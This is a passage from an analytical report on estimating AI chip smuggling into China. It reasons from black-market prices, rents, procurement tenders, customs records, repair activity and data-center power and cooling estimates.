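The shortage also raised the price of older machines. Servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Chinese companies could buy A100s lawfully until 2022, so many of these servers probably entered China years before the crackdown. Smuggling costs cannot explain the increase for those servers. Their owners gained because buyers who could not get anything newer bid for servers already in China.

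### Rents tell a different story

Many Chinese companies prefer to rent, partly so that American sanctions officials will not find Nvidia hardware on their books. By April 2026 the rent for a B300 server in China had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate the owner of a 7-million-yuan server needs 37 months to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity or repairs.

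Rent of 190,000 yuan for eight chips over about 730 hours comes to roughly $4.70 per chip per hour. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that Liquid Compute, which publishes an index of rental prices, put the hourly rate for a B300 at $7.72 in late October. The comparison is loose because the two figures are six months apart and a year's commitment normally earns a discount. Still, the rent shows no sign of the premium that buyers were paying for the same machine in April.

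In an older case, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, less than American ones charged, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The rental premium, measured as the ratio of Chinese to American prices, was below 1 even though restricted chips were reaching China at the time.

The likely reason is that rents depend on all the chips already installed in China, including older ones obtained lawfully, while the sale price depends on how hard it is to bring in another chip. A border crackdown therefore affects the sale price immediately and rents only gradually. Rents are also harder to observe because rental contracts are signed privately. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, agreed to rent 32 B300 servers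 inside China, and that Moonshot disputes them.

### Why a price does not give a quantity

A higher price can mean that fewer chips are arriving or that more people want them. Economists call this an identification problem: one number, the price, moves for two reasons, and the number alone cannot show which. Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. With a constant elasticity:

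*volume now ÷ volume before = (demand now ÷ demand before) × (price now ÷ price before)^elasticity*

"Demand" here means the number of servers that buyers would take at the old price. An elasticity of −1 describes buyers with fixed budgets, who buy half as many servers when the price doubles. Companies will cut back less if they need the servers to keep their customers, and more if they can easily switch to Huawei's chips. The table shows how the volume of smuggling would change after the price doubles, with the earlier volume set to 1.

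| Elasticity | Demand unchanged | Demand doubled | Demand tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The price doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, but the volume of trade could have fallen by three-quarters or doubled over that period. By November 2026 the price was at least five times its late-2025 level. At an elasticity of −1, a fivefold price rise means that the volume fell to a fifth if demand stayed the same, and did not fall if demand also grew fivefold.

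Growth on that scale is conceivable. The investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that use of models from three Chinese makers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February and March 2026, measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Demand for smuggled servers surely grew too, but probably by less, because better software lets the same server process more tokens and the companies could also turn to rented or Chinese-made hardware.

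An event that changed supply but not demand would help separate their effects on prices. The closest candidate is the March 2026 arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, on smuggling charges. Reuters' sources said that prices had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply after the grey market came under pressure. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) treats the arrest as the turning point and concludes that much less hardware was getting through. That is plausible, but token use was growing quickly in the same weeks and the H200 had not arrived. Separating these causes would require actual sale prices from just before and just after the arrest, but the only public figures are from "late 2025" and April.

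The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives a better comparison because it affected prices inside and outside China differently. After the announcement, sellers began seeking buyers for thousands of B300s that had apparently been meant for overseas data centers with Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. Between late October and late November, Liquid Compute's hourly rate fell by about 7%, to $7.19. Over roughly the same period, the asking price in Shenzhen rose from 17 million yuan to at least 20 million. A worldwide rush for AI hardware would have raised both prices, so the Chinese increase must have a cause particular to China.

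Even this does not isolate supply. The rule also increased demand on the black market, because Chinese companies that lose access to servers in Malaysia have a stronger reason to want smuggled ones at home. Around the same time, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which reduced what smugglers could divert. The thousands of unwanted B300s now on offer could also become new stock for smugglers. These effects would move the volume of smuggling at a given price in different directions, and nobody outside the trade can say which was larger.

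### Success or failure of the controls?

Officials can cite a premium of 5 as proof that the controls work, although critics can reply that the chips are still on sale at stalls in Shenzhen. The history of the premium supports the officials on one point, which is that a high premium is not a sign of heavy smuggling. The premium was at most about 1.5 in 2025, when the trade is thought to have been large (the Financial Times counted over $1 billion of restricted chips entering China in three months) and sellers compared the choice on offer to a seafood market. It rose as the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia went after the smuggling routes, and traders said that supplies had become harder to secure. When demand for a product is strong, a low premium should therefore worry a regulator more than a high one.

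The critics are right that a price of $3 million does not mean the smuggling routes have closed, and it makes the remaining ones very profitable. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars* treats the record prices as a sign both that evasion has become harder and that demand has held up. Smugglers' income depends on margin as well as volume. Suppose a group sells 1,000 servers at a profit of $100,000 each. If a crackdown cuts its sales to 400 but the profit per server rises to $450,000, its income rises from $100 million to $180 million, even though China gets 60% fewer servers from it.

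Large profits are thus a poor guide to the number of chips sold. A trader told the New York Post that people he knew were making $15 million a month from B300s and other chips. If all of that came from B300s, they would need to sell about six servers a month at November's prices, which left a margin of about $2.45 million per server before tax and other costs, or 53 at the margin in the Taiwanese case.

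Once quoted prices rise far enough, they also stop reflecting actual sales. The Huaqiangbei trader who quoted $3 million said that tighter supply raises the price, but that after a certain point hardly anyone buys, which is bad for business. If enforcement stopped every shipment, brokers and swindlers could still post offers, which might be the highest yet. A rising premium is reasonable evidence that smuggled chips have become scarcer relative to demand, but an analyst needs a count of sales or shipments from another source to learn whether fewer are arriving.

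### Nvidia's limiter for cryptocurrency miners

The price gap between a product with a lock and the same product without it can also show whether the lock is holding. No AI chip has yet carried a government lock long enough to provide an example, but Nvidia put a commercial one on millions of gaming cards. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have, so in February Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter, which it later called Lite Hash Rate. The card and its driver (the software that controls it) detected calculations typical of Ethereum mining and cut their speed by about half, while games ran normally.

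This rule was enforced locally and no law required it, so a miner who removed it unlocked the card without committing evasion.

Nvidia itself was the first to break the lock, by accident. In March 2021 it published a test driver containing internal development code that removed the limit on the RTX 3060 in some set-ups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it, so the company had to produce revised cards that would not work with that driver. Without the rollback protection that Petrie's offline licensing requires, a mistake like this by the maker is permanent for every chip already sold.

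In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to new versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080. That August the developers of NBMiner, a mining program, found a way to recover about 70% of full mining speed. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$, which had stolen internal data from Nvidia, demanded that the company remove the limiter. Nvidia did not, but that May NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full speed, and other programs soon did the same. The full unlock came about fifteen months after the first limited card and required only a software download.

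Before that, miners paid extra for used cards without the limiter, and sellers advertised them as such. Two things cap what a buyer will pay for an unlimited card over a limited one:

*price gap ≤ the smaller of (value of the blocked performance, cost of unlocking it)*

If a card would earn $3 a day at full speed and $1.50 with the limiter, a miner who expects to use it for 300 days would value one without the limiter at up to $450 more. Once free software restores 70% of full speed, the limited card earns $2.10 a day and the price gap can be at most $270. If the software restores full speed, the gap should disappear.

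A regulator who saw only the price gap could easily misread it. A large gap shows that people want the blocked performance and cannot restore it cheaply. If the gap disappears, the lock may have failed completely. Similarly, the small smuggling premium in 2025 meant that getting around the rule was cheap.

But the gap also closes if buyers no longer want the blocked performance, and that demand was falling in 2022. Ether, the currency that miners earned, fell from about $4,800 in November 2021 to little more than $1,000 in June 2022, and resale prices dropped for graphics cards of every kind. In September Ethereum changed its design and stopped using miners, which would have closed the gap even if the limiter had never been broken. A simple comparison of resale prices before and after the May unlock therefore mixes the effect of the software with the effect of the collapse in mining income.

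The price gap between limited and unlimited cards can shrink because somebody breaks the lock or because demand for mining disappears, so the gap alone does not show which happened. A broken lock makes the limited cards more useful, so they should gain value compared with cards that miners never wanted. When demand for mining disappears, the limited cards gain nothing and the unlimited ones lose their extra value. An analyst could distinguish the two cases by recording the weekly prices of both versions and of a card unsuited to mining.

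An unlock for AI chips might leave less of a trace in prices. Mining software spread quickly because its makers took a small share of each user's earnings and wanted as many users as possible. Someone who could defeat a licence lock on AI chips might instead sell the method privately to a few large data centers at a high price. The price gap between locked and unlocked chips on the open market would then stay wide while the biggest users ran without limits. The price of unlocking work would be a more direct sign. One of the men Caijing interviewed works for a company whose main business is to raise the performance of cut-down Nvidia chips. That could mean removing limits or just better tuning, but a published price for removing limits would cap the gap, and a fall in that price would suggest that the limits were getting easier to beat.

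### Gaming cards with extra memory

Buyers who cannot get data-center chips also turn to gaming cards, which workshops in China alter for AI work. The best-known conversion uses the RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in 2022 with 24 gigabytes of memory at $1,599. For AI models, that amount of memory is often a tighter limit than the card's speed. A workshop removes the processor and memory chips from the original circuit board and solders them onto a new one with room for memory on both sides. It adds memory chips to reach 48 gigabytes, loads firmware that supports them, and installs a flatter cooler so that several cards fit side by side in a server. In 2025 sellers commonly asked around $3,000 for a converted card.

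The conversion doubles the card's memory without making its processor faster. A model that used to need two cards may then fit on one. Converted cards become more attractive as the alternative gets more expensive, and by mid-2026 a 96-gigabyte RTX Pro 6000 cost up to 130,000 yuan, or about $18,000. Two converted cards have the same total memory but exchange data more slowly, and the shortage has probably raised their price too since 2025.

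Adding memory does not in itself break the American chip rules. An RTX 4090 has a total processing performance of about 5,300, above the 4,800 limit BIS set for gaming cards in 2023, whether the card has 24 or 48 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth, the other measure in the January 2026 policy, also stays about the same because the extra memory chips share the existing connections to the processor.

The legality of a converted card depends on how it got to China. Companies there could buy the RTX 4090 lawfully until the 2023 rule took effect, and afterwards they could buy the RTX 4090 D, a slower version that Nvidia designed to stay under the limit. A workshop that converts one of those cards is not evading the rules. An RTX 4090 that arrived after that without a licence was already contraband, and American rules forbid anyone from servicing an item they know was exported illegally. The finished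 cards may look the same in either case. An offer of 48-gigabyte cards is therefore weak evidence of evasion, and a rise in their price is mostly evidence that buyers cannot get or afford something better.

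## Online listings, purchase tenders and customs records

Researchers cannot tell from black-market prices how many chips are sold, so they have also counted written records of the trade. These are sellers' online offers, tenders (invitations to suppliers to bid for an order) published by public bodies in China, and exporters' descriptions of their cargo to customs.

### Listings and seller counts

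In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) searched three Chinese sites for restricted chips. These were the shopping platforms JD.com and Taobao, and Baidu Tieba, a forum that people also use as an informal market. Grunewald and Fist collected the listings with a program, then checked by hand whether each seller claimed to offer a restricted chip. They searched only for H100s and H200s. Nvidia released both after the American controls began, so these listings are unlikely to be stock bought lawfully before the controls, whereas A100 listings could easily be.

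They found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Tieba also stated how many chips they had. The average was about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives

*57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips*

which matches the total of around 100,000 H100s that Grunewald and Fist give for December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

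The calculation treats sellers who gave no quantity as if they had as much stock as those who did. But a trader with 150 servers has more reason to state a quantity than someone selling one card on Taobao. If a third of the sellers had the average stock, and the rest had a single server or ten cards, the total would be about 34,000.

The claimed stock is also suspiciously valuable. Semafor reported that a server with eight high-end chips cost around $300,000 in China in mid-2024, so 1,200 chips would be worth about $45 million. Some smugglers work on that scale, but that is a lot for an average forum seller to have tied up in goods. Many sellers were probably counting chips they thought they could order. If so, ten brokers who rely on one supplier with 1,200 chips would appear to have 12,000 between them.

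Grunewald and Fist expect that some listings are fake or offer counterfeits. They also think the search missed larger sales, because big buyers get better prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating directly with suppliers. They therefore treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and the method can't support much more than that.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, its reporters spoke to 25 of them but got only vague answers about volume. A month later, Swanson and Fu (2024) counted nearly 100 stores and contacted 11 for their New York Times investigation, *With Smugglers and Front Companies, China Is Skirting American A.I. Bans*.

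Nobody can add these counts together, because the same seller may be in both. If the newspapers had published names, the overlap would have given a rough total by the method biologists use to count fish:

*total sellers ≈ first count × second count ÷ number in both*

If two searches found 70 and 100 sellers, an overlap of 35 would suggest 200 sellers in total, and an overlap of 70 would suggest 100. Either estimate would probably be too low, because both searches would find the most conspicuous sellers, which would increase the overlap.

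Talking to sellers produced better evidence than counting them. Several told the New York Times that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and one showed evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to the mainland, according to The Decoder. WorldECR (2025) reported that the Wall Street Journal saw a contract and payment records for another order, in which a Shanghai customer had put about $3 million into escrow for more than a dozen servers. These documents are good evidence of an order, but the seller had not yet shipped the servers.

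### Offers without goods, and goods without offers

Advertisements can be hard to verify. On 15 September 2026, Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, offered Russian customers one B300 server that it said was in Malaysia. On 12 October it offered 80. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, compared the advertisements with trade records, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. Runli had shipped servers and semiconductors to Russian companies, but the records did not identify who made the processors, so WireScreen could not confirm that Runli had ever shipped a restricted chip. The increase could mean a large new delivery or just a message from another broker.

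Much of the trade probably never appears on a public site. In March 2024, a New York marketing executive allegedly used the messaging app WeChat to send his business partner a draft pitch for moving Nvidia chips to China, Fortune (2026) reported. A search of Taobao would not have found that message, or Hao Global's purchase of 60 H100 baseboards, each of which holds up to eight chips, directly from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hao Global told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, according to The Wire China. The Shenzhen company already had a supplier, so neither side needed to advertise.

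Such private sales can be larger than anything on a marketplace. According to DIGITIMES, the Chinese distributor Gate of the Era sold several hundred B200 systems for nearly $400 million. The figure comes from the Financial Times' reporting on the $1 billion trade of 2025, which Reuters could not independently verify (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

### Why sellers advertise openly

A Shenzhen dealer who advertises an H100 breaks no Chinese law. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, and Grunewald and Fist counted only six BIS export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia combined. A small dealer with no American business would also lose little if BIS blacklisted it.

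Suppliers further up the chain face greater risks. A company in Malaysia or Taiwan that buys servers under a false declaration can lose its supplier or face criminal charges, so it has no reason to advertise its stock online. Most listings therefore come from the last and safest stage of the trade. They can confirm that chips are on sale in China but seldom show how the chips got there.

### What a fall in listings would show

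If a new search of the same three sites found 60 listings instead of 132, it would be tempting to conclude that smuggling had halved. But the number of listings also depends on how quickly goods sell:

*listings visible at one time = new listings per week × weeks each one stays up*

If sellers post 40 listings a week and each takes three weeks to sell, a search finds 120. If demand then grows, sellers might post 60 a week and sell each in one week. A search would then find only 60 listings, even though sales had risen by half.

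Sellers might also move to private chat groups, or a platform might remove the advertisements. Chinese officials have their own reasons to discourage foreign chips, and their pressure could clear listings from the sites even if American enforcement had no effect. A search for H100s will also find fewer listings as buyers turn to the B300. An analyst then has to update the search terms, and the new count cannot be compared with the old one.

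Listings can also increase for reasons that have little to do with smuggling into China. For example, the remote-access rule of November 2026 left sellers with unwanted B300s.

An analyst could rule out some of these explanations by repeating the search every week, recording how long each offer stays up, and running the same search for a chip that is legal to sell in China. If listings for both chips fall together, the cause is probably the platform or the wider market. If only the restricted chip's listings disappear and its price rises, scarcity becomes more likely, though sellers could also have moved to private groups.

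### Tenders and contracts

Chinese universities, research institutes and military units publish tenders for many of their purchases. These tenders are more informative than anonymous advertisements because they name the buyer and often the exact chip, and the award notice names the supplier. But buyers announce a planned purchase, invite bids and award a contract before they receive any chips, and the public records usually stop before delivery.

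*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025), written for a company that sells access to such records, includes examples from different stages of purchasing. In April 2024, the Guangdong Institute of Intelligent Science and Technology awarded a contract for ten H100s. In January 2025, a department of China's Central Military Commission announced only that it intended to buy a server with eight H100s, and its notice required "genuine licensed products".

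*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 fact sheet from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, gives the most careful recent count, and it is small. In contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 on the last day of that period, so the new policy cannot explain these purchases.

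C4ADS warns that buyers often include the chips in large orders for many products, where a search can miss them. Some of its examples are also stronger evidence than others. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had published a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet chosen a supplier.

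WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is much broader, covering over 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These figures count records, not chips, and many of the records may date from before the relevant ban. The 70 A800 records come from the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could legally sell that chip to ordinary Chinese customers, although some military buyers were already on American blacklists.

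The records show that suppliers agreed to deliver, but not whether they did, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Some bids failed, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the military, had to relist several in another form after the controls of 2022 and 2023. A tender that fails twice before succeeding leaves three records for one purchase, and one that never succeeds leaves records for chips that nobody supplied. A rising share of failed tenders would suggest that restricted chips were getting harder to buy.

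Even a completed purchase may not involve evasion. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents in 2024 and found that ten Chinese institutions had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips from 11 little-known retailers between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, but it could not determine whether the retailers were selling stock from before the November restrictions (The Straits Times, *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*). The Standard's *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* reports that four universities bought servers with restricted chips in 2025 and early 2026, and it was again unclear where the servers came from. Notices from two of them, Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology, specify A100s. An A100 from old stock would have been about three years old or more by then, which is plausible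 for a second-hand machine.

Some H200s have now reached China lawfully. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in 2026 that American companies had sold "a small quantity of chips" to China and Hong Kong (FDD 2026). An H200 in a tender could now be legal, so the buyer's identity matters more than the chip. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, on an American blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*. The record does not show where the supplier got the chips, but a lawful sale is unlikely because BIS normally refuses licences for that university.

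The same university also rented restricted chips. In January it awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, for 882,700 yuan in total, almost exactly what it later paid for two chips. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records and found other institutions renting too, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. Counting only purchases would miss the institutions that rent, but adding up rentals would overstate the number of chips, because one server can appear in many contracts as customers change.

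Military buyers also disguise purchases. WireScreen found that units often asked suppliers to put Nvidia chips into servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the order looked domestic. A keyword search finds such an order only if the document names the chip.

In response, an Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically need 100,000 chips or more, far above what the Chinese military had requested. That is a fair point about training the largest models, but some military uses need fewer chips. One cyber unit wanted four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program, and four servers are enough for that.

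### Planned data centers in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported, based on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. This is two thousand times the number of chips in the C4ADS contracts.

A plan is weaker evidence than a contract, though. The companies had reasons to exaggerate, since an ambitious project can help win land, cheap electricity and official support. They may also have named Nvidia chips as a standard specification before they knew whether they could get any. Building work would show that a company was serious about the data center, but not that it had obtained the chips. The plans are good evidence that the companies wanted the chips and worried little about saying so in public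 documents.

### Repair shops

Repairs provide evidence of restricted chips in China that does not depend on new sales. Nvidia does not service these chips there, so their owners need someone else to fix them. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's advanced chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One company said it repaired up to 500 a month, and another said up to 200.

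Repairs are harder to invent than stock, because a customer has to own a chip and run it before it breaks. They also allow a rough calculation:

*chips in use = chips repaired per year ÷ share that need repair each year*

If those two companies worked at full capacity, they would repair 8,400 chips a year. That would imply 168,000 chips in use if 5% needed repair each year, or 42,000 if 20% did. The repair rate could be high, since smugglers may handle chips roughly and owners often run them day and night. These estimates would include A100s that entered China lawfully before the ban and leave out chips that were sent to other workshops or scrapped.

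The number of chip repairs responds slowly to enforcement. If smuggling stopped tomorrow, the chips already in China would still break, and repairs might even increase as owners kept old machines running longer.

### Customs records

Researchers can buy shipment records from companies that collect trade data. The official product codes cover broad groups such as computers or processing units, so a search for restricted chips relies on the exporter's description. The search is less likely to find shipments that exporters have deliberately mislabeled.

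All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, searched customs records and found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese buyers. In July and October 2024, a Vietnamese company called Etron sent 8 and then 16 A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong, a subsidiary of an electronics manufacturer in Suzhou. In early 2025, a Malaysian freight company sent two consignments to a firm in Chengdu that the investigators could not trace.

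The label on one of the Malaysian consignments read "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. All Eyes on Wagner suspects an attempt to disguise the cargo. But a smuggler would have had reason to leave out "H100", so a clerk's mistake is at least as likely.

C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Two Hong Kong importers, Profit New and ELB International, dominated the trade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, about 65% of the total value, so the total depends heavily on one importer's records. ELB also appears in the earlier study, so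 the two investigations probably overlap and their figures should not be added together.

Some of the more valuable records lacked weights or freight costs, or gave suspiciously round values. Those are reasons to look more closely, but poor record-keeping is common in lawful trade too. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, which could innocently explain why a chip went there from Taiwan, but not why it continued to Hong Kong without an American licence. A few shipments may have been legal, because the search included AD102 chips, which Nvidia uses in the RTX 4090 gaming card, and Chinese companies could import that card until the 2023 rule took effect.

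False descriptions probably hide far more. On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth about $12.1 million that the exporter had declared as electronic components, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That consignment was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS count, and a search for "H100" or "Nvidia" would not have found it. Chips that travel in luggage may leave no shipment record. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* reported that in 2023 a student took six Nvidia cards from Singapore to China with his personal belongings.

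The largest sums in customs records are for shipments that may be entirely lawful. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider under investigation, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Tom's Hardware describes all of it as moving to China, but C4ADS gives the figure for imports into Southeast Asia. Aivres, a California company with a Chinese parent, shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* notes that the records do not establish any illegal transfer to China. If 5% of Megaspeed's imports had gone on to China, that share would have been worth $230 million, 17 times the C4ADS total for documented diversion.

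Company accounts raise a similar problem. Grunewald and Fist note that Singapore provided 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than local demand seemed to justify, and infer that a sizable share of the chips went to China. But Nvidia reported sales by the customer's billing address at the time, which may differ from where the chips went. A Chinese company could be billed in Singapore for servers it lawfully used in Malaysia.

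Serial numbers provide a firmer link between a server's declared buyer and its final location. In November 2026 Bloomberg News obtained documents that a company had filed with Chinese authorities about a data center in Shanghai. The documents listed the serial numbers of servers with H800 chips. A person familiar with Dell's sale of 22 such servers to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, confirmed that the numbers matched those servers, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. The match doesn't show who moved the servers, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

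### Claimed stock and documented purchases

In general, the larger the number of chips a source suggests, the weaker the evidence behind it.

| Trace | Chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for western data centers, Bloomberg | over 115,000 | companies' stated intentions |
| Listings in December 2024, Grunewald and Fist | about 100,000 | sellers' claims, extended to sellers who gave no figure |
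| Hong Kong shipment, New York Times | over 2,000 | evidence that a trader showed to reporters |
| Customs records, 2023 to 2025, C4ADS | about 440, at $30,000 each | exporters' own declarations |
| Servers in Shanghai, Bloomberg | 176, at eight per server | matching serial numbers |
| University contracts, July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS | at least 56 | purchase documents |

The claimed stock in the CNAS search is about 1,800 times the number of chips in the C4ADS contracts. However, the CNAS figure is for a single date, while the C4ADS figure covers purchases over six and a half months, a year later. The two also cover different buyers, since private technology companies and cloud providers, which probably want most of the chips, do not have to publish tenders.

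The gap therefore does not show that the sellers were lying, nor that universities secretly bought another 100,000 chips. To get from the contracts to a total, an analyst would need to know what share of all purchases they represent:

*total purchases = documented purchases ÷ share of purchases that the search finds*

If the C4ADS search found one chip in 20, the total for the period would be 1,120. If it found one in 1,000, the total would be 56,000. C4ADS is confident that its count is too low, and WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) supports this. *Deep Learning* examined 54 procurement records from seven months at Tsinghua University alone, and found awards for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. This evidence suggests that the C4ADS search missed purchases, but it isn't enough to calculate how many.

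Researchers could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the listings. They could ask each seller for a dated photograph of the chip's serial number, then ask Nvidia who first bought the chip. Repeated serial numbers would show when brokers were advertising the same chips, and the original buyer's name would help separate diverted chips from lawful ones. Sellers would soon learn to refuse or send forged photographs, so the first round would probably be the most useful.

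## Data-center power, heat and cooling

Whatever the paperwork shows, a buyer has to run its chips to benefit from them. Running chips draw electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. A data center therefore needs a power supply and cooling equipment in proportion to the chips inside. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

### From chips to watts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's own server with eight of them also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards, and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to allow for switches and other shared equipment. The result is IT power, which covers all the computing equipment but not the cooling.

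Engineers call the ratio of a whole site's power to its IT power "power usage effectiveness", or PUE. For peak conditions Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 at the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere. The full calculation is

*site power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE*

For 10,000 H100s it gives:

| Stage | Power per chip | Power for 10,000 chips |
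|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 0.7 kW | 7 MW |
| Servers | 1.28 kW | 12.8 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.45 kW | 14.5 MW |
| Whole site, with cooling | 1.7 to 2.0 kW | 17 to 20 MW |

These are maximum values. Average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance, so this site would average roughly 10 to 16 MW.

A common rule of thumb is 10 MW per 10,000 H100e. It understates the IT power of actual H100s but is reasonable for the mix of chips now in large data centers, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's estimates for four American sites show how much this ratio varies. The Omaha figures come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (September 2026).

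| Site | IT power | Capacity | MW per 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 12.7 |
| Google, Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 11.9 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 8.5 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 8.1 |

Epoch AI often estimates a site's computing capacity from its power, so these ratios partly reflect its assumptions about which chips each owner has. It expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by late 2028, or 4.4 MW per 10,000 H100e. Older chips raise the ratio. An A100 does less than a third of an H100's arithmetic and needs about twice as much power for the same computing capacity.

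An analyst can't infer much about a site's computing capacity from its IT power alone. A site with 100 MW of IT power would have about 34,000 H100e if it used A100s, about 69,000 if it used H100s, and about 124,000 if it used Abilene's mix of chips.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, commonly uses about 10 kilowatts in non-AI data centers. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and equipment outside the building releases it. Common designs use either a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over coils filled with refrigerant.

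Epoch AI looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation around a large building. From above, the cooling units look like boxes with fans on top. Together, these features distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Chinese substations are often in their own buildings, which makes them harder to recognise.

Epoch AI then counts the cooling units and measures their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it has worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. It calculates

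*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment must also remove. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building specifies a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard conversions.

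Few estimates are that close. In theory, Epoch AI's model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were 77% to 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data, so errors could be larger at sites outside that data.

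If the model estimates a site's power at 100 MW, uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 means the actual power could be from 71 to 140 MW. If the site's chips could also be anything from H100s to the mix at Abilene, its computing capacity could be from about 50,000 to 170,000 H100e.

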